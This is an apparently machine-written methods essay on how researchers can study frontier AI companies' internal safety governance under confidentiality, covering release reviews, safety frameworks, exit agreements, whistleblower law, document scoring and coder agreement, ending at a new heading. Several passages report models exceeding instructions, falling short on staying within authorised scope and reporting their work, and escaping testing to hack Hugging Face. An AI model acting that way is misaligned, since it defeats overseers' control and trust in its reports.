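# How to study the governance of advanced AI inside organisations when the data are confidential

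## What is studied and why the evidence is hard to reach

Organisational governance is the set of decision rights, rules, reviews and oversight bodies by which an organisation directs and limits its own AI development. It matters most at frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. These companies test their own models for dangerous capabilities, judge how much risk to accept, and decide whether to release a model to customers. Governments have begun to regulate these steps, in part by having companies write down their own procedures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, is both its compliance document under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the public summary of its safety procedures under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

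Researchers who study how organisations govern advanced AI want to know who makes decisions, on what evidence, and whether safety rules change what a company builds and releases. They mostly work from outside these organisations. The relevant emails, test results and minutes are confidential, the people who were present may misremember, and few outsiders saw the decisions being made.

### The visible parts of governance

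Researchers cannot observe governance as a whole, so they look for its parts: boards, safety committees, safety frameworks, release approvals and escalation routes. OpenAI has published something about each, so it is a convenient example.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. The company does not deploy a model that reaches "High" capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, safeguards must also be in place during its development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

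Under the same document, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders from different functions recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The committee may also be able to delay a release until the model meets safety criteria, a power OpenAI announced in 2024, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*, a Dutch trade-press report. The announcement does not show whether the committee has used this power.

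These bodies review specific models when a company is deciding whether to approve their release. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says its advisory group reads reports on the model, including one on the model's safeguards, assesses the residual risk (what remains once the safeguards are in place) and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI also commits to documenting why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. Researchers would want to read these justifications because they are contemporaneous records, meaning documents made at the time of the decision, like emails, minutes and memos.

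An escalation route is how a concern reaches someone with the authority to act on it. OpenAI's incident response plan lists escalation by employees among the ways the company may learn of a safety incident, alongside automated monitoring, user complaints and press reports. Staff then determine the incident's severity and notify the relevant internal teams.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July of that year, covers Risk Reports, external review of them, and publication and redactions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the reports as assessments of overall risk and marginal risk (roughly, what a model adds to the risk already present), together with the company's reasons for going ahead. If a decision to proceed rests partly on the marginal assessment, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term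 Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in choosing directors, must approve it.

Because these parts appear in public documents, researchers can score them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades each company's text criterion by criterion. One company scored 90% for having a board committee that oversees risk decisions and 0% for oversight bodies outside the board, for an average of 45% on oversight. The grades measure only what is written, so a company with a forceful review group that it had never written about would also get zero.

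### The release question

Did an internal safety review change whether, when or how a company released a model? We call this the release question. A review might lead the company to withhold the model altogether, delay it, or release it differently, for example to fewer customers, with tighter filters or with a capability switched off. The question is narrow enough to have an answer in any given case, and it is central to governance because a review that never affects any product is hard to distinguish from a formality.

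A case from September 2026 shows how much can be public while the answer stays uncertain. OpenAI announced that it would hold back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to the user, as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and keeping it from giving up on difficult tasks. The new model had improved at persisting with such tasks. Beaumont (2026) attributed the decision to concerns voiced by the company's own researchers, in the Associated Press article *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*.

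This is decent evidence that safety findings influenced the decision, because the stated reason is specific and withholding a finished product is costly. But neither article mentions the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee, and researchers can voice concerns outside a review. Other pressures also favoured delay. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions. Its chief executive had publicly backed a slowdown, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Any of these might have delayed the model without a review, or made a review's objection easier to accept.

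### Five kinds of claim

Some disagreements about cases like this one are about what kind of claim is being made. In *Selecting Empirical Methods for Software Engineering Research*, Easterbrook, Singer and colleagues sorted research questions by the kind of answer they call for. Their scheme is more detailed than governance research usually needs, but five of its categories cover most governance questions.

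| Kind of claim | The release question in that form |
|---|---|
| That a practice exists | Does the company have an internal body that reviews models for safety before release? |
| How common it is | Of all the models that frontier AI companies prepared for release in the past three years, what share did a review delay, restrict or stop? |
| How it works | Who sends test results to the reviewers, who hears an objection, and who can overrule it? |
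| What it causes | Would the same model have come out sooner, or with weaker safeguards, if no review had taken place? |
| How it should be designed | Should reviewers hold a veto, or only advise the executives who decide? |

These claims need very different amounts of evidence. One reliable document can establish that a review body exists, at least formally. A claim about frequency needs a denominator, which for releases is every model a company considered releasing, including those the public never heard of. Without this base rate, nobody can call a particular case normal or unusual, as Easterbrook and colleagues point out, so we can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra is a rare exception or one of a dozen similar cases.

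Claims about cause are even harder to establish. Suppose a researcher finds that models with critical reviews tend to be released late. The reviews may have caused the delays. Or the delays may have made the reviews more critical, if a launch slipped for commercial reasons and reviewers used the extra weeks to find more problems. Bad test results may also have caused both, by alarming the reviewers and by persuading the engineers to wait regardless of the reviews. Easterbrook and colleagues add that two things may develop together without one clearly causing the other, which seems quite likely in a company where reviewers and engineers talk every day.

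Design claims depend on all the others. Someone who recommends a veto assumes that companies overrule advisory reviews, that they do so often enough to matter, and that a veto would change the outcome. The recommendation also involves a judgement about how much delay to accept for a given gain in safety, which evidence about companies cannot settle.

### What researchers have studied so far

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of the field. It covers 161 peer-reviewed studies of how people in industry do responsible AI work, a term that includes fairness, transparency, privacy and accessibility as well as safety.

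The researchers began with 45 papers they already knew and ran keyword searches in four computer science databases. Databases in other disciplines had cruder search tools, so the researchers screened the first 300 results of each query and then searched the relevant journals one by one. They followed citations backwards and forwards until they found no new studies. To qualify, a study had to concern AI practices in an industry setting and gather evidence from practitioners. The search ended in August 2025.

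Interviews are the most common method, used in 106 studies. Surveys appear in 28 studies and workshops in 26. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which the researcher watches and questions people as they work, and only two ran controlled experiments. The counts overlap (18 of the workshop papers also included interviews), so they can't be added to get the total number of studies. They also omit research based purely on company documents, because the reviewers excluded case studies without human participants.

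Even so, this literature consists mostly of practitioners' reports about their work, which can support claims about how participants see a process running. With only two experiments in 161 studies, it gives very little support to claims about cause.

More than 120 of the papers mention that companies often rank responsible AI work below other AI development, and Deng and colleagues found that practitioners frequently met resistance from leadership when such work would cost money or delay a launch. This agreement is widespread, but it comes from people in similar positions, largely engineers, responsible-AI specialists and user-experience researchers, who have some reason to feel under-resourced. Executives, lawyers and compliance officers might describe the same launches differently, and they are among the groups that Deng and colleagues want researchers to study more.

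Frontier AI companies are also understudied. Most of the 161 studies concern older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that predict or classify, and it is unclear how far their findings apply to companies rapidly building large generative models. Deng and colleagues specifically call for research inside these companies, preferably through long-term observation, and say that access to practitioners is a significant constraint. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so people inside the industry also report this problem.

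*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews from August and September 2025. The participants included research scientists at frontier AI companies and people who had left those companies. One part of the interview covered deployment decisions, but the main subject was the automation of AI research, and a research scientist does not necessarily see how a release decision ends.

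The literature is thin partly because of secrecy, but researchers also lack time, funding and participants. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about what held back their research with human participants. On a scale from 0 to 4, lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8, the highest scores among the twelve barriers in the survey. Lack of participants is probably a bigger barrier in research inside frontier companies, whose executives must be harder to recruit than the students and crowdworkers some of the study's interviewees mentioned. Lack of time is surely a barrier there too. One interviewee said that field studies depend on building partnerships and might take ten times the effort for a smaller result.

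### Why the evidence is hard to reach

Three obstacles recur whatever method a researcher picks: confidentiality, retrospective bias and the researcher's late arrival. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) observes that only companies hold the user logs, safety incident reports and internal evaluation results. Academics who gain access through a partnership typically need the company's approval to publish, and employment contracts and the duty to protect sources keep further information confidential. Retrospective bias is the systematic error in accounts given after the event. It comes from forgetting, hindsight or self-justification, and psychologists have measured it. Researchers also usually arrive late. A company may have settled how it handles releases while it was small, in conversations that nobody minuted, years before anyone thought to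 study it. Missing records make the other two problems worse, because a document written at the time is the best check on a faulty memory.

These obstacles also bias the evidence that does get out, because what a company discloses differs systematically from what it withholds, and the people who agree to talk differ from those who decline. This selection problem is especially awkward for the release question. OpenAI has promised to publish its Preparedness findings with each frontier model release, but that promise does not cover a model that a review stopped for good. Reviews would then be least visible where they had the most effect. The opposite bias is also possible, because a company gains credit for announcing that it held a model back for safety but not for admitting that executives overruled the reviewers.

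Decoupling is a gap between an organisation's formal policy and what its members do. Deng and colleagues use the related phrase "symbolic compliance" for committees and documents that satisfy a regulator without changing practice. They draw on the legal scholar Lauren Edelman, who traced the pattern in personnel departments that grew in response to anti-discrimination law, and on Ari Waldman, who later found it in corporate privacy work. They suggest that something similar may already be emerging in responsible AI. A review board that met before every launch and never changed one could be an example, but it is equally possible that engineers expected a strict review and fixed the problems beforehand. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the number of the board's interventions whether its review is ineffective or very effective.

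The usual remedy is triangulation, which means checking a claim against sources or methods whose errors are independent of each other. Easterbrook and colleagues explain that every method has flaws, but the flaws differ, so a researcher can choose methods that compensate for each other's weaknesses. Independence is hard to achieve. CBS News and the Associated Press both reported why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but both relied on the same statement from Jain, so they count as one source for explaining the decision. A dated memo from the reviewers would be a second source, as would an engineer who had opposed the delay and had no reason to flatter the safety team.

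## What confidentiality keeps out of the evidence

Frontier AI companies keep governance information confidential mainly to protect trade secrets, security, personal data and legal privilege, or because contracts restrict what staff can say. Each reason blocks different evidence, so a researcher who knows which one applies can sometimes ask for evidence the company can share. For example, a company that won't share test results for security reasons may still be willing to say when its reviewers saw them.

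### What each reason hides

A trade secret is information that is commercially valuable because competitors lack it. At a frontier AI company this includes training methods, product plans and intended launch dates. Nobody can tell whether a review delayed a model without knowing when the company had meant to release it. Because of competition, companies also keep the daily work of their development teams private. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) gives this as a reason why research concentrates on regulations and company policies, which are easier to access. Jarvers got around the problem by studying a start-up where he already worked.

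Security can justify withholding details that could help someone misuse or steal a model. If testers find that a model can assist with a cyberattack, the company has good reason not to publish the prompts that worked or the gaps in its filters. Outsiders may then learn that the model crossed a danger threshold but not see the evidence, so they can't judge whether the reviewers overreacted or underreacted.

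SB 53, the bill that became California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, lets companies redact their published safety documents on both of these grounds, as well as for public safety, national security and compliance with other laws. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, which requires a company to describe the character of a redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and to keep the unredacted information for five years. A researcher therefore learns that information is missing and roughly what kind it is.

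Personal data includes users' conversations with a model and employees' personnel files. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was for misconduct, which she denies, and had nothing to do with her objections. Her personnel file might help settle the matter, but the company could hardly publish it without exposing her and her colleagues. Outsiders have only two incompatible accounts, each from a party with a lot at stake.

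Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. It can cover a lawyer's view of whether a launch is lawful and, if lawyers ran an internal investigation, much of what the investigators wrote. The underlying facts are not privileged, so telling a lawyer the date of a review meeting doesn't make that date privileged. But even a company that fully trusts a researcher has a reason not to share a privileged memo, because showing it to an outsider can waive the protection. An opponent in court might then demand the memo too.

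Contracts with staff limit what they can say. Non-disclosure agreements make testimony scarcer by barring people from revealing confidential information, whether it flatters or embarrasses the company. Non-disparagement agreements bar criticism, even if it rests on public information, but leave former staff free to praise the company, so testimony becomes more favourable as well as scarcer. Interviewing more people who signed the same non-disparagement agreement won't correct this bias.

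### The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, wrote that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives (quoted in Willison, 2024). Acknowledging that the agreement existed would also breach it. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the share of the company that they had already earned. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake.

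Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied publicly that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement. Vox then obtained hundreds of leaked documents. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers giving the company the power to take back former employees' vested equity. The documents also showed a pattern of pressure on departing staff to sign.

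Here a contemporaneous record conflicts with a later account. The signatures are strong evidence that the provision was formal company policy, approved at the top. They are weaker evidence that Altman knew about it, because executives sign long documents without reading every clause. An email explaining the clause to him would be much stronger evidence. Even if OpenAI never took back any equity, as he claims, the provision could still have done harm, because a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out. A count of enforcement actions would therefore miss most of its effect.

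On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees from their non-disparagement agreements. Outsiders can't easily tell who was still bound, because anyone under the original terms would have broken them by saying so.

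The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. As Sayidali and colleagues recount, the signatories objected that broad confidentiality terms kept them from speaking up, and that existing whistleblower laws were little help because the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge for permission to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which they accused of abandoning its non-profit roots (Fortune, 2025).

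Researchers can use these public statements, but people who risk money or enter a lawsuit to criticise a former employer probably feel more strongly than the average former employee. Non-disparagement agreements therefore distort the evidence by silencing mild critics and leaving the most determined ones overrepresented. It helps to ask former staff what they signed and whether the company has since released them from it, because a release alone may explain why the same person said different things in early 2024 and in 2025.

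Terms still vary between companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, asked them about such clauses in a questionnaire. OpenAI answered that its confidentiality clauses could affect some public disclosures but exempted reports to regulators or within the company. It said it used non-disparagement clauses only where the company and the employee agreed not to disparage each other. xAI said it had no clauses that could deter safety disclosures, though it kept its whistleblowing policy private. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, declined to answer the questions on whistleblowing. These are the companies' own descriptions, which a researcher would want to check against the contracts.

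### Whom the law protects

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not use contracts or policies to stop these "covered employees" from reporting serious dangers, or retaliate against those who do. To be protected, employees need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". That term covers specified kinds of incident, such as a model evading its developer's control, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

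Other employees have some protection too. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a violation of the Act to the authorities, and that a large developer violates the Act if it doesn't follow its own safety framework. If a framework required a review before each release and an executive skipped one, an engineer who knew could report it to the state's attorney general, who would then have direct evidence on the release question.

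Researchers would probably not see whistleblower reports made under SB 53. The law exempts them from California's public records law, and from 2027 the attorney general will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them each year. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter. The channel should at least create records inside the company at the time concerns are raised.

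The institute also identifies several gaps in SB 53. The law does not protect outside evaluation firms or contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models for dangerous behaviour. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for other violations. A lawsuit may be a better deterrent, because once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

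For research, the list of protected recipients matters most because it leaves out academics and journalists. Covered employees can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. An employee who describes a confidential release review to a researcher therefore gets no protection from SB 53, even if the same account would be protected in a letter to the attorney general.

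The law may change. OpenAI opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, after its models had escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September 2026, New York's attorney general asked AI workers to report dangerous or unlawful conduct (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). She opened a confidential portal for these complaints (Mondaq, *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*).

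A federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further than SB 53 by covering former employees and independent contractors. In *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025), its sponsors argue that severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage staff from approaching the federal government. The bill was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Even if Congress passes it, the Act is meant to protect reports of danger or wrongdoing, and governance researchers mostly want to hear about ordinary decision-making.

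### What researchers owe the people who talk

Because the law protects participants so little, much of their safety depends on the researcher. Before consenting, a participant should know what the researcher will publish, who will see the raw notes, and what might force the researcher to hand them over. They should also know that the researcher's promise doesn't change their own contract, and that an employee can't waive the employer's rights over its confidential information by agreeing to an interview.

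Consent is harder to judge inside a small organisation. At the start-up in Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos's study, Jarvers was both a researcher and the company's AI Governance Officer, and the chief technology officer approved the study and helped select the participants. An outside researcher helped run the workshop, and Papakyriakopoulos supervised the work independently. Despite these sensible precautions, a developer might have found it awkward to refuse to take part.

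The same study illustrates deductive disclosure, in which someone identifies an anonymous source from details such as role, date and employer. About ten people worked in development and related roles. If a paper about such a team quoted "a senior engineer who doubted the need for documentation", the engineer's colleagues would probably know who it was. Readers could also identify the company by looking up where the first author worked.

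Even in a large company, a few details that seem harmless separately can together identify a participant. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, 60 of whom test models for safety. Eight of those testers attended the review of a certain model, and one of the eight has since left the company. "A former safety tester who attended the review" then identifies one person. The employer is best able to work out who it is, because it has the attendance list, and it may also have the strongest motive. Researchers should therefore check a draft against what an insider knows. Letting participants review their own quotations helps, because they often know which detail would identify them.

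Researchers can disguise the organisation as well as the person. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 practitioners in finance, health, technology and other sectors. Eight reported that their organisation used a review board for algorithms or AI. The researchers described each board by sector, membership and powers but withheld its name, because many of the names were so distinctive that publishing them would have breached the study's privacy protocols.

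The study anonymised its eight boards but still shows an important difference between them: three had no decision power. One of those three, the only board in the technology sector, reviewed documentation as part of the release process. But because the company is anonymised to protect the source, nobody outside the study can compare the board with the company's public statements, or return in two years to see whether it still exists.

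Anonymising an organisation works badly when few others resemble it. Hundreds of hospitals might have an AI review board, but "a frontier AI company overseen by a long-term benefit trust" can only be Anthropic. The researcher can leave out the trust, which may be essential to the explanation, or combine several companies into one description, which makes it impossible to say how any one of them works. Changing details to mislead readers is worse, because other researchers may later analyse the false details as data. Vaguer descriptions are safer, provided the researcher says where they are vague.

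Careful storage limits the damage from a leak. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and has confidentiality terms with developers, refers to unreleased models by animal codenames and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see the model's outputs. It also warns staff about calendar entries that appear on meeting-room displays. An interview project could use codenames for participants, keep the list that links them to real names in a separate encrypted file, and delete recordings once someone has checked the transcripts. After that, nobody can check a disputed quotation against the recording.

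### When a court demands the data

Researchers can keep data from colleagues and hackers, but a subpoena (a legal order to produce documents or testimony) may override their promises of confidentiality. The best-known case is the Belfast Project at Boston College, which recorded interviews with former republican and loyalist paramilitaries from 2001 to 2006. Interviewees understood that their tapes would stay sealed until they died. In 2011 the US government subpoenaed some of the tapes on behalf of the British authorities, who were investigating the 1972 murder of Jean McConville.

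The college's agreement with the project's director promised confidentiality only as far as American law allowed, but the form that interviewees signed left out this limit. In 2012 a federal appeals court rejected the researchers' attempt to block the subpoenas, although it later reduced the number of interviews that the college had to surrender. In 2019 a Belfast judge ruled that the tapes were too unreliable to use against one interviewee, who had by then faced prosecution for about five years.

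Lawsuits involving AI companies can also lead to demands for private communications. In 2025, OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed several non-profits during the company's litigation with Musk. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, said OpenAI had asked for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the company wanted to know which journalists, former employees and others his organisation had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI said it made the requests to find out whether Musk was backing its critics.

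The recipients of these subpoenas were advocacy groups, and anyone who receives a subpoena can object to it or ask a court to narrow it. But a researcher who had interviewed the same former employees would hold very similar messages, and would need a lawyer to protect those messages. US health researchers can obtain certificates that let them refuse to identify participants in court, but a study of how companies approve product launches would be unlikely to qualify.

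A researcher can honestly promise to keep someone's identity confidential unless a court orders otherwise, and to resist such an order by specified means. Data are safest if the researcher never collected them, or deleted them on a schedule fixed in advance. Destroying data after a subpoena arrives, or when litigation is clearly coming, can be a crime.

### Reasoning from silence

Suppose a company refuses a researcher's request for evidence about its release reviews. Bayes' theorem, applied here to invented numbers, gives a way to work out whether the refusal suggests that something is wrong.

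Let 30% of companies have a serious governance problem. Those with a problem withhold the evidence with probability 0.5, and the others with probability 0.1. Out of 100 companies, 30 have a problem and 15 of them stay silent. Of the other 70, 7 stay silent. That makes 22 silent companies, 15 of which have a problem:

P(problem | silence) = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.15 / 0.22 ≈ 68%

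The remaining 78 companies disclose, and 15 of them also have a problem, so disclosure lowers the probability of a problem to 15/78, or about 19%. This estimate uses only the fact that a company disclosed something. Reading the evidence would change the estimate again.

The 68% figure depends on how much more often companies with a problem withhold evidence than companies without one. In the example they withhold it five times as often, which multiplies the odds of a problem by five, from 3:7 to 15:7. The table keeps the 30% starting point and changes only how often companies without a problem withhold evidence.

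| Companies with a problem withhold | Other companies withhold | Probability of a problem after silence | Probability of a problem after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 68% | 19% |
| 50% | 40% | 35% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 70% | 23% | 42% |

In the last row, a company's silence is weak evidence that it is well run. This could happen if well-run companies published little because they had strict security and cautious lawyers, while badly run ones published a lot to improve their image.

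Nobody observes these rates. To estimate them, a researcher would have to know which of the silent companies have problems, and those companies don't disclose that. The 30% is also a guess. If only 10% of companies had a serious problem, silence at the same withholding rates would raise the probability that a company has one to only 36%.

How much a company's silence tells us depends partly on the reason for it. If lawyers tell every company in litigation to say nothing, good and bad companies will withhold at similar rates and a refusal means little. Some organisations deliberately make their silence uninformative. METR, for example, warns its staff not to confirm that they lack access to a model, because people could then draw conclusions when staff decline to answer. Zhipu AI's refusal to discuss whistleblowing could reflect a weak policy or a general reluctance to fill in foreign questionnaires,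 so it should probably shift our view only slightly. Silence is more informative when a company departs from its usual practice. If OpenAI released a frontier model without the Preparedness findings it has promised, that would be a worse sign than the same omission by a company that never publishes any.

### How much should stay secret

Some secrecy protects the public. Instructions for getting past a model's safeguards would help attackers, and so would details of how a company guards its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. In SB 53, the California legislature kept incident reports and internal-use risk assessments out of public records, saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Confidentiality can also make people more candid. Employees are more likely to report a colleague's mistake, or describe it to a researcher, if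 what they say won't appear in the press.

Critics answer that companies can use the same arguments to avoid scrutiny, and the history of SB 53 gives them some support. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists amendments that removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and replaced public risk assessments of internally used models with confidential summaries for a state agency. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the final law also dropped a reference to third-party audits, which would have checked whether companies followed their own safety plans. Companies now initially decide what to redact, and outsiders can read the stated justification but not the missing text. OpenAI's exit agreements are a clearer case, because forbidding people to mention that an agreement exists protects no technical secret.

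Both sides have a point, but about different information. The case for secrecy is strongest for technical details, such as how a test worked or where a safeguard failed. It is much weaker for basic facts about a decision: whether a review took place, what the reviewers recommended, who made the final choice and when. Those facts would help a great deal in answering the release question. They may be commercially sensitive before a launch, but much less so a year later, so delayed publication would meet many of the objections. However, reviewers who expect publication may write more guardedly, or raise their most serious doubts only in conversation. Researchers would then get more documents, but each would reveal less of what the reviewers thought.

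## Public documents and company self-reports

Public documents are the easiest evidence on AI governance to obtain because researchers don't need permission to read them. Anyone can also check a quotation. But companies write these documents partly for customers, regulators and investors, so they are good evidence of what a company has promised or admitted but weaker evidence of what it did.

### What companies publish, and what only regulators see

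A safety framework sets a company's general rules. Around the time it releases a model, the company publishes a system card, which some companies call a model card, to report that model's tests and safeguards. The two documents are most useful together for the release question, because a researcher can check whether the tests in the card match those in the framework.

A company files its corporate charter with the state where it incorporates. The charter gives the company's legal purpose and often the rules for choosing directors. It can show who has the power to replace executives who overrule a safety review, but not whether anyone has used that power.

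A company must publish a prospectus before it sells shares to the public. Z.ai, formerly known as Zhipu AI, and its competitor MiniMax each issued one before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so a company has a stronger reason to be accurate there than in a blog post. To guard against such lawsuits, lawyers tend to list every conceivable risk, so a warning that safety problems could delay a product is poor evidence that they ever have.

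Questionnaires such as the Future of Life Institute's fill some of the gaps. Companies write all of this material for outsiders, unlike the internal emails that become public as court exhibits.

The law requires some of these disclosures. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, which must also cover models they use only internally. The European Union works differently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that companies can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice, and that signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53, takes effect in January 2027.

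| Document | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| Safety framework (SB 53) | The public, with redactions |
| Transparency report on each new frontier model (SB 53) | The public, with redactions |
| Summary of risks from models in internal use (SB 53) | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident (SB 53) | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Safety framework (EU code) | The AI Office, with a public summary in some cases |
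| Report on each model, including why the company judged its risks acceptable (EU code) | The AI Office, with a public summary in some cases |

The last document would help most with the release question, but outsiders can't read it in full. Under SB 53, it is still legally unclear what counts as a company breaking its own framework, and companies may respond by making fewer or vaguer promises.

### How to score a document

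Document scoring compares companies' safety frameworks by breaking the judgement into small steps. Other people can repeat these steps, whereas they cannot check one reader's overall impression of which framework is strongest. In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, published a very detailed example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which covers twelve companies.

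The researcher first chooses criteria, preferably from a source outside the documents, so that no company's text sets the standard. SaferAI derived 65 criteria from earlier work that adapted risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to frontier AI. It describes this benchmark as aspirational, so a low score means that a framework falls far short of what SaferAI would expect of a mature high-risk industry, but the company may still be ahead of its competitors.

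Each criterion then needs a definition of what counts as evidence. For example, to meet the risk tolerance criterion, a company must state the maximum risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as economic damage for cyberattacks and as a number of deaths for biological weapons. SaferAI scores each criterion on a seven-level scale, from 0% if it is absent from the text to 100% for exemplary treatment, and gives "we may consider" a lower score than "we will".

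Researchers must also decide which documents to read. SaferAI's first assessment, in 2024, used everything a company had published. The new assessment used only frameworks, partly because using everything would have favoured big companies, which publish more, and partly because a system card may describe something a company did only once.

The choice of weights can also change the ranking. SaferAI grouped its criteria into four equally weighted dimensions (risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance). Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, mainly because Anthropic scored 49% on governance and OpenAI 35%. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total, and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally, OpenAI would come first. Neither weighting is obviously wrong, so the one-point lead is not very meaningful.

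Coders then read the texts and assign scores. One SaferAI researcher scored three of the dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency between companies. Language models can do part of this work. Strauss and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 on generative AI. Researchers who do this should compare a sample of the model's labels with a human coder's.

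Finally, the researcher publishes the quotations behind the scores, so that a company or critic who disputes a score can find the exact sentence it was based on. SaferAI published the quotations and its reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, which came to over 100,000 words.

### Measuring agreement between coders

Two coders should score the same texts separately before they discuss them, because their agreement shows how much the result depends on who did the reading. The raw percentage is too generous, since even two people marking items at random would sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

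κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items the coders agree on, and pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each coder uses each label.

Suppose two coders check 100 items and mark each as present or absent. They agree on 80, and each marks 70 as present.

| | Second coder: present | Second coder: absent |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: present | 60 | 10 |
| First coder: absent | 10 | 20 |

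By chance, both would mark an item present with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and absent with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. That makes pₑ = 0.58, so:

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

The coders achieved about half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance, a level researchers often call "moderate". That might be enough to support a claim that most companies lack a particular practice, but not a ranking in which adjacent companies differ by a point or two.

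Kappa is sensitive to how common each label is. If both coders had marked 90 of 100 items as present and still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 0.82 and kappa would be −0.11, slightly worse than guessing. The same problem arises when most items are marked absent, as with safety frameworks, where nearly every company scores zero on many criteria. For graded scales like SaferAI's, weighted kappa treats a disagreement between 25% and 50% as smaller than one between 0% and 100%.

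SaferAI's researchers revised their scores until few disagreements remained. This probably improved the scores, but agreement after discussion doesn't show how much their first readings differed. A high kappa would show only that the coders were consistent, but two people with the same training can misread a sentence in the same way.

### What the main evaluations found

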